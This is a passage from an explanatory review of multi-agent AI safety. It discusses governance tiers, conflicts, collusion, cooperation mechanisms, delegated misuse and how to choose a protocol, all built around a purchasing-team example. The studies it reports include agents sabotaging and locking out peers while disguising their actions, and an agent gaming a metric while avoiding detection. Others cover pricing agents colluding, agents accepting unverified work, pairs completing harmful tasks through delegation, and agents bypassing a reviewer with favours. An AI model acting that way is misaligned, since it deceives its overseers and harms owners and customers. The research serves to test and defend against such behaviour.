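One rule meant to close this gap did well in a very small test. A program enforced it by stopping an agent from continuing its own work until the agent had sent the update to both colleagues. The team completed all four test cases with the rule, one without it, and none with a general reminder to coordinate instead. Only one of the three agents used a language model, a small one that needed extra software support to complete the task even when nothing changed.

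A letter about a supplier's new bank account combines these difficulties, since the team may lack the old phone number, the letter may be forged, and the supplier may really have changed accounts. A protocol for this case could collect each agent's facts before any recommendation, confirm the account through a source the sender doesn't control, and recheck the plan's inputs before payment. None of these studies tested the three measures together, and the extra steps might interfere with the work. In the simulation, doubling the time limit raised the first policy's total from 24 to 34 of 36, so some of its failures came from running out of time while it handled messages.

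## When agents serve different owners or conflicting goals

The company that runs the purchasing team can order its agents to share a fact, check an account or stop work, but it has no such power over a supplier's agent. If that agent says that stock is low and prices will rise tomorrow, this may be a sales tactic, and the purchasing supervisor has no right to read the agent's records or change its instructions.

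Messages between agents are also harder to judge when the agents have different owners. Specialist agents that share what they have approved help their employer, but suppliers' agents that share their planned prices may cost their customers money. Even agents with the same owner can end up working against each other if two managers give them incompatible instructions.

### Three tiers of governance

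The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. The tiers come from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government commissioned.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Failures that become prominent | Examples of controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation runs them all | Bad hand-offs, errors that spread | Fixed message formats, a mix of models, an orchestrator, saved states to return to |
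| Federated governance | Several organisations, under rules they have agreed | Collusion, bad-faith bargaining, overuse of shared resources | Conditions of entry, shared identity systems, joint monitoring, automatic halts |
| Open environment | No common authority | Fake identities, attacks on shared infrastructure | Narrow permissions for one's own agent, or voluntary standards |

Each tier in the table has the problems of the tiers above it but fewer of the remedies. In one experiment under a single owner, an agent made up a contact list, and another created an empty file for it. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had been lost and tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them it had never existed. A single owner can restore every agent to a state saved before the mistake. If five companies owned the agents, any company that wanted to do this would need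 the other four to cooperate.

Federated governance replaces some of this power with an agreement. A marketplace could require every supplier to share its agent's logs, then halt trading if prices start to move together. It could also require tests of whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them.

In an open environment, a company can restrict its own agent, for example by letting it request quotes but not commit money, or it can deal only with agents that meet a voluntary standard. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems, which aren't yet widely established. Without them, a purchasing agent that asks three unfamiliar agents to vouch for a supplier may get all three answers from the supplier itself (a Sybil attack).

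According to the Gradient Institute, the available controls depend entirely on how much governance the agents share, not on their task or architecture. This is plausible as a claim about which controls an organisation has the power to impose. But the framework is a catalogue, so a builder can't use it to determine which controls would work best.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested a conflict that could happen inside one company. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

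- Force: an agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to stand down or on some other way to settle the matter.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on at the end.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, blocked access and disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the agents explained their instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

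The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, so it gives little information about the damage done before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

A truce can also go against an owner's wishes. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Three colleagues might accept such a contest, but if the agents represented three companies, two of them would have conceded something their owners had never agreed to give up.

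All three agents ran on the same model, so the results may not hold for agents from different developers. They also had enough access to lock one another out, which least privilege would have prevented. Anthropic didn't test whether the conflict would still have escalated with tighter permissions or a rule that a named person must approve any change of language.

### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers of the same product compete on price. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

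The collusion through the private channel is clear, but the matching prices are ambiguous evidence of collusion. Sellers with identical costs would also converge on one price, close to cost, if they competed fiercely. Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion but doesn't report how far prices stayed above the wholesale price.

Other experiments give stronger evidence of tacit collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that two LLM sellers with no way to communicate can reach prices above the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits set prices 36% above the competitive benchmark with three sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. LLM agents also failed to sustain collusion against Q-learning agents, an older kind of program that learns by trial and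 error. A market operator might therefore reduce collusion by admitting more sellers and more kinds of agent.

### Ending collusion that has already formed

An operator that discovers collusion might remove the reward for it or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both responses on pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But the log was always too large to send through the message channel, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject every time. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, so accepting usually earned more points than rejecting.

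Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting each other's work against the rule, based on 15 histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
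| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent after the reward ended stopped the mutual acceptance because the new agent always rejected unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 56–99% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned within five episodes, even when the new agent ran on a different model.

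Repairing the channel worked much better. Once complete logs could get through, the agents that had colluded accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work with planted faults.

This study is small, and the collusion it examines is unusual. The agents couldn't follow the rule without losing points, so their behaviour looks more like a shared workaround than a cartel. The repair let them follow the rule and still earn the reward. Sellers in a cartel can't earn the same profit honestly, so a better channel may only help them coordinate. The result on memory may be more relevant to markets, since an agent that keeps its history could keep colluding with its next partner.

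### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Agents with different owners can also have good reasons to cooperate. Suppose a purchasing agent and a supplier's agent each decide whether to share an honest forecast (cooperate) or a misleading one (defect). The table gives their payoffs in points, with the purchasing agent's first.

| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
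| Purchasing agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Purchasing agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, each earns one more point by defecting, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares four mechanisms that can change this outcome.

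When the same agents play repeatedly, they can punish a defection by defecting in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, lasting cooperation earns an agent an expected 2/(1 − δ) points, while defecting once and then being punished earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns more when δ is above one half. In the experiments δ is 0.8, so cooperation earns 10 points and defection earns 7.

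Under a reputation mechanism, agents change partners every round but can see each new partner's record, so a defector risks punishment by agents it has never met.

With mediation, an agent can delegate its choice to a third party. The mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

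A contract attaches payments to actions. If an agent that defects against a cooperator has to pay the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make cooperation stable among rational agents, provided that further rounds are likely enough under repetition and reputation. However, universal defection also remains stable, so the proof isn't enough to predict what LLM agents will do.

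The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Each model was to maximise its own points. The agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there were three other main games:

- Public goods: three agents choose whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
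- Traveller's dilemma: two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 dollars, and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense.
- Trust: one agent chooses whether to invest more money with another, which chooses whether to share the returns.

The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The percentages are based on the average payoffs across all six models.

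| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 83% | 84% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust | 9% | 89% | 67% | 81% | 78% |

Contracts did best on average, but repetition did best in the trust game. In a stag hunt, which the researchers added as a baseline, reputation did best, averaging 4.96 out of a possible 5 points, while contracts did worst of the four mechanisms, averaging 4.33. Each combination of models played only three times, so a difference as small as the one between 83% and 84% means little.

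The reputation column covers the simpler of two versions. In the other version, agents could also see the records of their partner's earlier partners, and cooperation fell in all four main games, so more information about strangers doesn't necessarily make them easier to trust.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn the most. The share of the possible gain rose to at least 99% under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. This suggests that cooperation can survive competition between models, although the population contained only six general-purpose models and no agent built to exploit the mechanisms.

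### When a promise makes things worse

The best mechanism also depends on what an agent gains from knowing that the other will cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned risks from a public database into 1,535 short scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

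| Game | Source of difficulty | Best joint outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by defecting | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but both suffer most if neither does | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays most but is risky if the other doesn't join | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% |
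| No conflict | The same outcome is best for both | 100% |

A model that cooperates in one game may not do so in another. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts, while GPT-5.2 reached it in 59% and 31%. Wording also mattered, as models chose the self-interested equilibrium about 91% of the time when given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without a story. This fits the near-universal defection in *CoopEval*, whose games also had little context.

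Cobben and colleagues then added descriptions of mechanisms to the prompts of six models. A mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 points. Binding agreements on what to do raised it by only 3. Unlike the contracts in *CoopEval*, these agreements don't change the payoffs, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Agreements made outcomes much worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. Models often went straight when told that the other would swerve. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with binding agreements and to 26% with non-binding messages. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a credible promise to hunt the stag gives the other hunter a reason to join. Before letting agents exchange promises, a builder should therefore work out what a selfish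 agent would do if it believed one.

The models read descriptions of these mechanisms but never used a working one, so the results are better evidence of how models respond to the descriptions than of how well the mechanisms would work.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

Both benchmarks count only the players' payoffs. In the traveller's dilemma, "cooperation" means that two sellers keep their price at 5 dollars and don't undercut each other down to 2. The extra 3 dollars that customers pay doesn't affect the score. By this measure, contracts succeeded because they helped the sellers achieve 71% of the possible gain. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion, and this game shows how easily that could happen.

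The same communication channel that lets agents resolve a conflict on a shared project can therefore also let competitors' agents fix prices. The agents rewriting the server program had to talk to discover that their instructions conflicted. If three suppliers' agents talk in the same way and agree to raise their price from 11 to 14 dollars, the purchasing company, which had no say in the agreement, pays 3,000 dollars more for 1,000 units.

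A protocol can treat the two groups differently. Agents in one company could talk freely, as long as a person decides between incompatible instructions. Competing suppliers' agents could use a fixed format that covers stock and delivery dates but leaves no room for discussing prices. This wouldn't prevent collusion through public prices, so somebody would also have to monitor the market and penalise it, as the program with fines did in the simulated Cournot market. A federated marketplace can appoint somebody to do this, but nobody has that authority in an open environment, where a buyer's best protection may be to seek quotes from more sellers.

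### What would show that a mechanism carries over

*CoopEval* supplied the conditions each mechanism needs, which an open environment may lack. Repetition requires agents to recognise a former partner, and reputation requires records that nobody can fake. Mediators have to follow their published plan, and contracts require somebody to collect the payments.

The payoff table shows how much some of this support matters. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3 points instead of 2. If strangers start by cooperating and a new identity costs less than 1 point, an agent can profit by defecting and changing its name every round. Contracts are more robust in this example. If the 2-point payment is collected with probability *p*, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

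2*p* > 1

so enforcement needs to work only a little more than half the time. A larger payment could make up for weaker enforcement, provided that the defector can pay.

Researchers could test this by keeping the games and models the same and removing the support step by step. They might make new identities easier to get, let the mediator sometimes depart from its plan, or leave some contracts unpaid. A mechanism that still worked under these conditions, even against agents designed to exploit it, would be a good candidate for open settings. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) proposes "mechanism cards" that would record what each mechanism requires, how well it performed and what safety failures occurred.

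The tests also need to account for people outside the agreement. Researchers could run the server conflict and the pricing game with the same models under three conditions: no channel, a private channel and a channel that an outsider can read. They would measure how many conflicts end in a settlement both owners accept, and how far prices rise above the competitive level. If the readable channel settled as many conflicts as the private one without raising prices, that would be good evidence for using it between strangers. If it also raised prices, the builder would have to decide whether unsettled conflicts or inflated prices are more likely in the market where the agents will trade.

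## Whether better models make the protocol matter less

A capable and well-aligned team of agents might be able to organize how it works together, without needing a designer to set up contracts, signatures and monitored channels. A designer has to choose the protocol before the work starts, but the agents learn what the task needs as they go and can change roles without retraining. Well-aligned agents should also refuse a harmful request whoever passes it on.

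Some newer models already come close to this in some settings. GPT-5.4 rarely completed harmful browser tasks under any protocol that Hagag and colleagues tried, so the choice of protocol could make little difference there. Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents ended nearly all their conflicts in a truce.

The argument that better models make the protocol matter less combines three claims: that better models refuse more misuse, that they coordinate better, and that they respect the limits of their role. A model could improve in one of these ways and not in the others.

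### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 20,000 synthetic tasks with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks ranged from a simple security review to disputes between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance director. The study compared four main protocols:

- Coordinator: one agent assigns roles to the others, which then work in parallel.
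- Sequential: agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- Broadcast: all the agents announce the role they intend to take, then make a final choice after reading the announcements.
- Shared: all the agents choose at once, using a record of roles from earlier tasks.

An LLM judge scored the results from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

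| Protocol | GPT-4.1-mini, 8 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the best protocol scored 44% higher than the worst. Dochkina attributes this to the information each agent had when it chose its role. Announced intentions can change, old records may not fit the new task, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement, but finished work shows what the team still lacks. In the best protocol, agents work in a fixed order, so later agents have finished work to read, and they choose their own roles, so they can fill the gaps they find.

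However, the comparison with the coordinator doesn't isolate the benefit of free choice, because the coordinator's agents worked in parallel and couldn't read one another's finished work. A team with assigned roles might have done just as well if it had worked in the same fixed order as the team that chose freely.

The results also give little sign that protocols matter less with better models. The 44% figure comes from a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, although Dochkina presents it as the effect of protocol among strong models. The sequential protocol's lead over the coordinator was similar across models, at 13% in that pilot, 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. This comparison is rough because the pilot used different tasks and smaller teams.

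Better models may still benefit from more freedom. In another test, teams of Claude agents scored 3.5% higher when they organised themselves than when they had fixed roles, while teams of GLM-5 agents scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only above some threshold of capability. This is plausible, but two models are too few to show where the threshold is.

Dochkina defined a risk measure that covered compliance failures and errors but reported it only as part of a combined index, so the study can't show whether self-organising teams were safer. Letting agents sit out could be a problem in a purchasing team, because the one that sits out may be the only one that would have checked the supplier's bank details.

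### A task graph that the team maintains

LATTE, a framework that Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) present in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, lets agents revise their plan but keeps some decisions with a lead agent. The plan is a graph of subtasks that records which must finish before others can start, the status of each and usually the agent assigned to it. The team works in rounds:

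1. The lead drafts the graph.
2. The software finds the subtasks that are ready, meaning that nobody has started them and everything they depend on is finished.
3. The lead assigns ready subtasks to workers, or idle workers claim them. The software activates only as many workers as there is work for.
4. Workers do their subtasks, mark them complete and add any new ones they discover.
5. The software alerts the lead to stalled workers. Only the lead can take a subtask back, declare it finished or order a check.

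The researchers tested LATTE on data analysis, debugging and extending a code library, using teams of five agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

| Team | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Decentralised | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Task graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| Pipeline with fixed roles (MetaGPT) | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

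The two teams that couldn't revise their plan or roles did worst, which supports leaving the plan to the agents. LATTE's lead in accuracy over the decentralised team could be due to chance (p = 0.16), so its clearest advantages are lower cost and fewer conflicts. Agents overwrote one another's work about 4 times per run with LATTE, compared with 35 times in decentralised teams.

LATTE is still a protocol, though, because its designers decided who may change what, and those rights matter for safety. Suppose a purchasing team's graph requires a worker to confirm a new bank account before the executor pays. If the worker stalls, the lead could mark the check as finished, and the software would then treat the payment as ready. The graph would record the lead's change but not stop the payment. Mieczkowski and colleagues let the lead decide whether to order checks, and leads ordered them in 19%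 of runs. The experiments measured accuracy and efficiency, not policy violations.

### Skilled agents that coordinate badly

If general ability were enough for coordination, the models that do best at ordinary tasks should also work best together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, using a survival game called ALEM. Teams of three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some goals require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment, or one agent to quickly finish what another has started. The table shows scores on the hardest setting as a percentage of the maximum.

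| Team | Ordinary goals | Coordination goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 came second among the 13 models on ordinary goals, but did worse on coordination than a much smaller Gemma model that scored half as high on ordinary goals. So although GPT-5.4 completed few harmful tasks in the browser, it did not coordinate well, at least in this game.

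Better models can also depend more on the protocol. When Tessera and colleagues removed the agents' ability to send messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by 12 points, to 5.3%, while Gemma 4 31B's fell by 5, to 3.8%. Gemini's score fell further because it had made better use of messages, particularly to agree on timing. All six teams that mixed three models scored lower on coordination than those models averaged in same-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 points, although most did better on ordinary goals.

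A simpler game shows one way that capable agents can fail. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied agents that must work together without any prior agreement. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game to gain a point or less.

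Removing the wall gives the pair a certain 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob acts on the signal, and *m* is the probability that he understands it as Alice intended, signalling is at least as good only when

10*m* − 10(1 − *m*) ≥ 5

which means that *m* must be at least 75%. Without a prior agreement, Alice has no good reason to expect that, since "on" could equally well mean cat or dog.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean dog and considered this the natural reading. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

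The agents solved this game when both were given the same short written principles for avoiding any signal that could equally have meant the opposite. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2, but they also made agents too cautious in games where the players could have established a convention during play. Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers could agree on such principles in advance, which would itself be a small piece of protocol.

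Some newer models coordinate better, as Anthropic's truces suggest, but general ability doesn't reliably predict which ones will. A company can't infer from a model's mathematics or coding scores that its agents will work well with each other, let alone with another developer's agents.

### Whether refusals carry over to teams

The evidence on misuse is more favourable to better models, but a model that refuses harmful requests when alone may not refuse them in a team. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks in areas such as cyberattacks, privacy and manipulation. They tested each model alone, then as a pair of agents in which one could delegate to the other, then as a pair with simulated tools.

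| Model | Alone, task completed | Pair, task completed | Pair with tools, harmful tool call made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% | 16.3% |

Qwen3-Max completed the fewest harmful tasks alone but the second most as a pair, so testing only single agents would have ranked it far too favourably. Claude completed ten alone and two as a pair. Gemini's and Kimi's totals each changed by two tasks, which may be due to chance. The last column counts tool calls, not completed tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

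The delegating agents had an extra instruction that the single agents lacked, so delegation doesn't explain the whole difference. When Ying and colleagues removed the instruction for two models, DeepSeek's pair completed 46.9% of tasks and GPT-5's 40.8%, both still well above the single agents. Safeguards also affected models differently. A warning that the delegating agent would be responsible for its subordinate's actions reduced DeepSeek's completion rate from 77.6% to 22.4% but raised GPT-5's from 36.7% to 53.1%.

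Claude's results and GPT-5.4's browser results support the claim that some models refuse misuse well enough for the protocol to make little difference. They don't show that better models in general do this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also capable and neither became safer in a pair.

### Favours that bypass the reviewer

A model's ability to refuse misuse does not help when nobody intends harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) describes how cooperative agents can undermine a protocol just by helping one another.

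Their main benchmark, FavorBench, has two agents with separate tasks in the same code repository. Each agent owns some files, and the software stops it from editing the other's. Suppose one agent, Alice, needs a change to a file that the other, Bob, owns. She should ask a reviewer, which rejects changes that would harm other teams. The reviewer is available for two warm-up tasks and unavailable for the next ten. Bob can still edit his file, so he can make the change for Alice without review. The researchers call this a favour. They never asked the agents to do favours and gave them no shared reward, and the agents' roles never switched, so Bob couldn't expect a favour in return.

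Half of the ten tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's service. A safe alternative always existed. To check for harm, the researchers ran the absent team's tests, which the agents couldn't see. If these failed, they undid only the favour, and counted the favour as harmful if undoing it fixed the failure.

They adapted a second benchmark, CooperBench, which uses real code repositories but has no absent team. The FavorBench figures below come from runs whose warm-up tasks contained no traps.

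| Model | FavorBench tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm | CooperBench tasks with a favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0% | 89.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative, yet it bypassed the reviewer in 29% of tasks on one benchmark and 89% on the other. Avoiding harm and keeping to a role are therefore different abilities. A company that measured only broken services would not have noticed that the model was bypassing the reviewer until doing so caused harm.

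Agents often helped without being asked directly. When Choudhury and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna's agents to send requests only to the reviewer, direct requests stopped. But owners who saw the requests in the shared channel still did favours in 61% of tasks, compared with 86% without the instruction. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours.

That result makes the behaviour look less like disobedience. The original instructions told agents to send changes to other agents' files through the reviewer, but Bob was editing his own. He had to infer that the rule was also meant to stop him from making Alice's change. Spelling out that limit in the protocol took GPT-6-Luna from doing favours in most tasks to doing none.

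A program could enforce the same limit. If *W* is the set of files that an edit changes and *T* is the set that the agent's current task requires, the program would allow the edit only if

*W* ⊆ *T*

Ownership alone is a looser limit, because an agent may own many files unrelated to its current task. The stricter rule would also block harmless favours and leave Alice no proper way to finish while the reviewer is unavailable. Keeping the reviewer available was better for both safety and productivity. In a separate set of runs where it stayed available throughout, the agents did no favours and requesters completed 93% of their tasks, up from 54%.

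### Comparing older and newer models

The study of favours used one model from each of four developers, so it can't show whether better models respect roles more. The other experiments have a similar limitation because they compare models that differ in training as well as ability. None of them tested the most capable models available in October 2026.

A better test would take an older and a newer model from the same developer and run both under the same protocols, including one in which the agents organise themselves. It would measure harmful-task completion, coordination failures and unreviewed changes separately. For each measure *V*, the importance of the protocol *p* for a model *m* is the gap between the worst and best results:

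*D*(*m*) = max *V*(*p*, *m*) − min *V*(*p*, *m*)

If better models make the protocol matter less, *D* should be smaller for the newer model. A small *D* isn't enough to show this by itself, because a model can be about equally unsafe under different protocols, as Llama 70B was in the browser star and mesh. The researchers would also have to count the legitimate work each team finished.

To test whether agents respect their roles, researchers could remove the purchasing team's reviewer halfway through the day, just as one specialist needs a change to a supplier's file that the other specialist controls. Both specialists would be able to report the work as blocked. Researchers would run the test with the limit on the second specialist's role unstated, then stated in its instructions, then enforced by a program. If the newest models report the problem even when nobody has stated the limit, designers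 can leave more to them. If they report it only when the limit is stated, somebody still has to foresee each limit and write it down. If only the program stops them, it is still needed even with better models.

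## How to choose and test a protocol for a given deployment

A company that wants agents to pay its invoices has to choose a protocol for the models it can use now. It can start by listing the possible harms, mapping what each decision depends on, and setting the limits that ordinary software can enforce. With those limits in place, it can test a few protocols, including a single agent, and choose one. It needs to test again whenever it changes a model, a tool or the work.

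### From a list of harms to a shortlist

The purchasing team could cause at least four kinds of harm, and no single measure covers them all.

| Harm | Measure | Limit enforced outside the agents | What still depends on the protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company overspends its budget | Policy violations | The payment tool checks the balance before each payment | Which invoice to pay when the budget can't cover both |
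| A thief receives a supplier's money | Policy violations | The tool holds any payment to a new account until a person confirms the account by phone | Getting the supplier's old phone number to the caller |
| An employee has the team pay an invented supplier | Harmful-task completion | The supplier must be on a register that the employee can't edit | Noticing a false supplier already on the register |
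| An honest supplier goes unpaid | Safe completion and ordinary task success | The tool alerts a person after two days | Finding the missing document |

For each decision, the company then writes down which facts the decision needs, which agent can get them, who controls their source and which other decisions it affects. Reid and colleagues recommend breaking a workflow down like this to find where one agent's failure could spread and which critical jobs have no backup.

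On the purchasing team's map, two specialists draw on one budget, so they need a shared record of approvals. Only one of them can open the old contract that contains the supplier's phone number, so whoever calls the supplier needs a way to get the number without relying on another agent's summary. The map also marks what outsiders control, including everything in an incoming invoice and any supplier's agent that joins the exchange.

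The company sets the limits before it makes the shortlist because every candidate should run under the same limits. Otherwise, the company could credit a protocol with safety that came from the payment tool. The company should also count the forbidden payments that each team requests, even though the tool rejects them.

A reasonable shortlist for this team has three protocols:

- One agent reads all the records and requests payments.
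- A supervisor in a star receives both specialists' findings and has an explicit duty to check the budget and the bank details.
- The specialists message each other directly, and each also sends its findings to the executor.

The single agent can't lose a fact in a hand-off, so a team is worth using only if its benefits justify the extra cost and hand-offs. But the single agent also reads invoices from strangers, and an instruction hidden in one could make it request a payment directly. The tests have to include such invoices, or they will make the single agent look safer than it is.

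### Choosing a transport protocol

If the agents come from different developers, the company also has to choose a communication protocol for them. Du and colleagues compared A2A with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Best result | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions about documents | A2A, average success score 9.29 | ANP 7.28, Agora 6.27, ACP 5.25 |
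| Working through a queue of 1,000 requests | ACP, 9.66 seconds per request | A2A 9.70, ANP 11.36, Agora 13.14 |
| Continuing after three of eight agents crash | A2A, kept 99% of its earlier rate of finding answers | ACP 92%, ANP 87%, Agora 81% |
| Protecting messages about medical questions from attack | ANP and Agora, all five protections | A2A and ACP, three of five |

No transport protocol was always best, and some of the differences matter little. ACP and A2A were statistically indistinguishable in speed. In the crash test, the agents found answers in only about 15% of cases even before the crashes, so the percentages measure how well communication survived, not how well the teams worked.

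Du and colleagues also built ProtocolRouter, which selects a transport protocol for each part of a system. It first rules out protocols that lack a required feature, such as end-to-end encryption. It then chooses among the rest by stated preferences and, if available, past measurements of performance. On 60 written scenarios that called for 180 choices, it got 71.2% of the choices right from the specifications alone and 81.7% with past measurements. When a scenario called for five choices, it got all five right only 10% of the time from the specifications alone and 25% with past measurements.

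Applying hard requirements first is sensible, because it stops a company from trading encryption for speed. The evidence that the router improves a running system is weaker. In the crash test, recovery took 6.55 seconds with the router and 8.00 seconds with A2A, the best fixed choice. But the router had also chosen A2A, so its choice of transport protocol can't explain the improvement.

The purchasing company could require encryption and proof of the sender's identity, then pick the fastest protocol that offers both. It would still need to test who can authorise a payment, because the four scenarios didn't cover that.

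### Deciding what to test

Reid and colleagues wrote their guidance for teams under one organisation's control, so it applies to the purchasing team as long as no supplier's agent takes part. They describe six ways such a team can fail and suggest how to look for each. The purchasing examples here are invented.

| Failure | Purchasing example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent's error spreads | A specialist reads 4,200 dollars as 42,000 and the others rely on it | Insert the error and record what stops it |
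| Agents misunderstand each other | "Supplier checked" refers to the name, but the executor takes it to cover the bank account | Search the messages for ambiguous terms and ignored questions |
| Similar models share a weakness | Both specialists accept the same forged letter | Show each agent the same new forgeries separately and compare their mistakes |
| Agents conform | A specialist drops a correct objection when the others disagree | Add false answers from colleagues and count how often the agent gives up a correct one |
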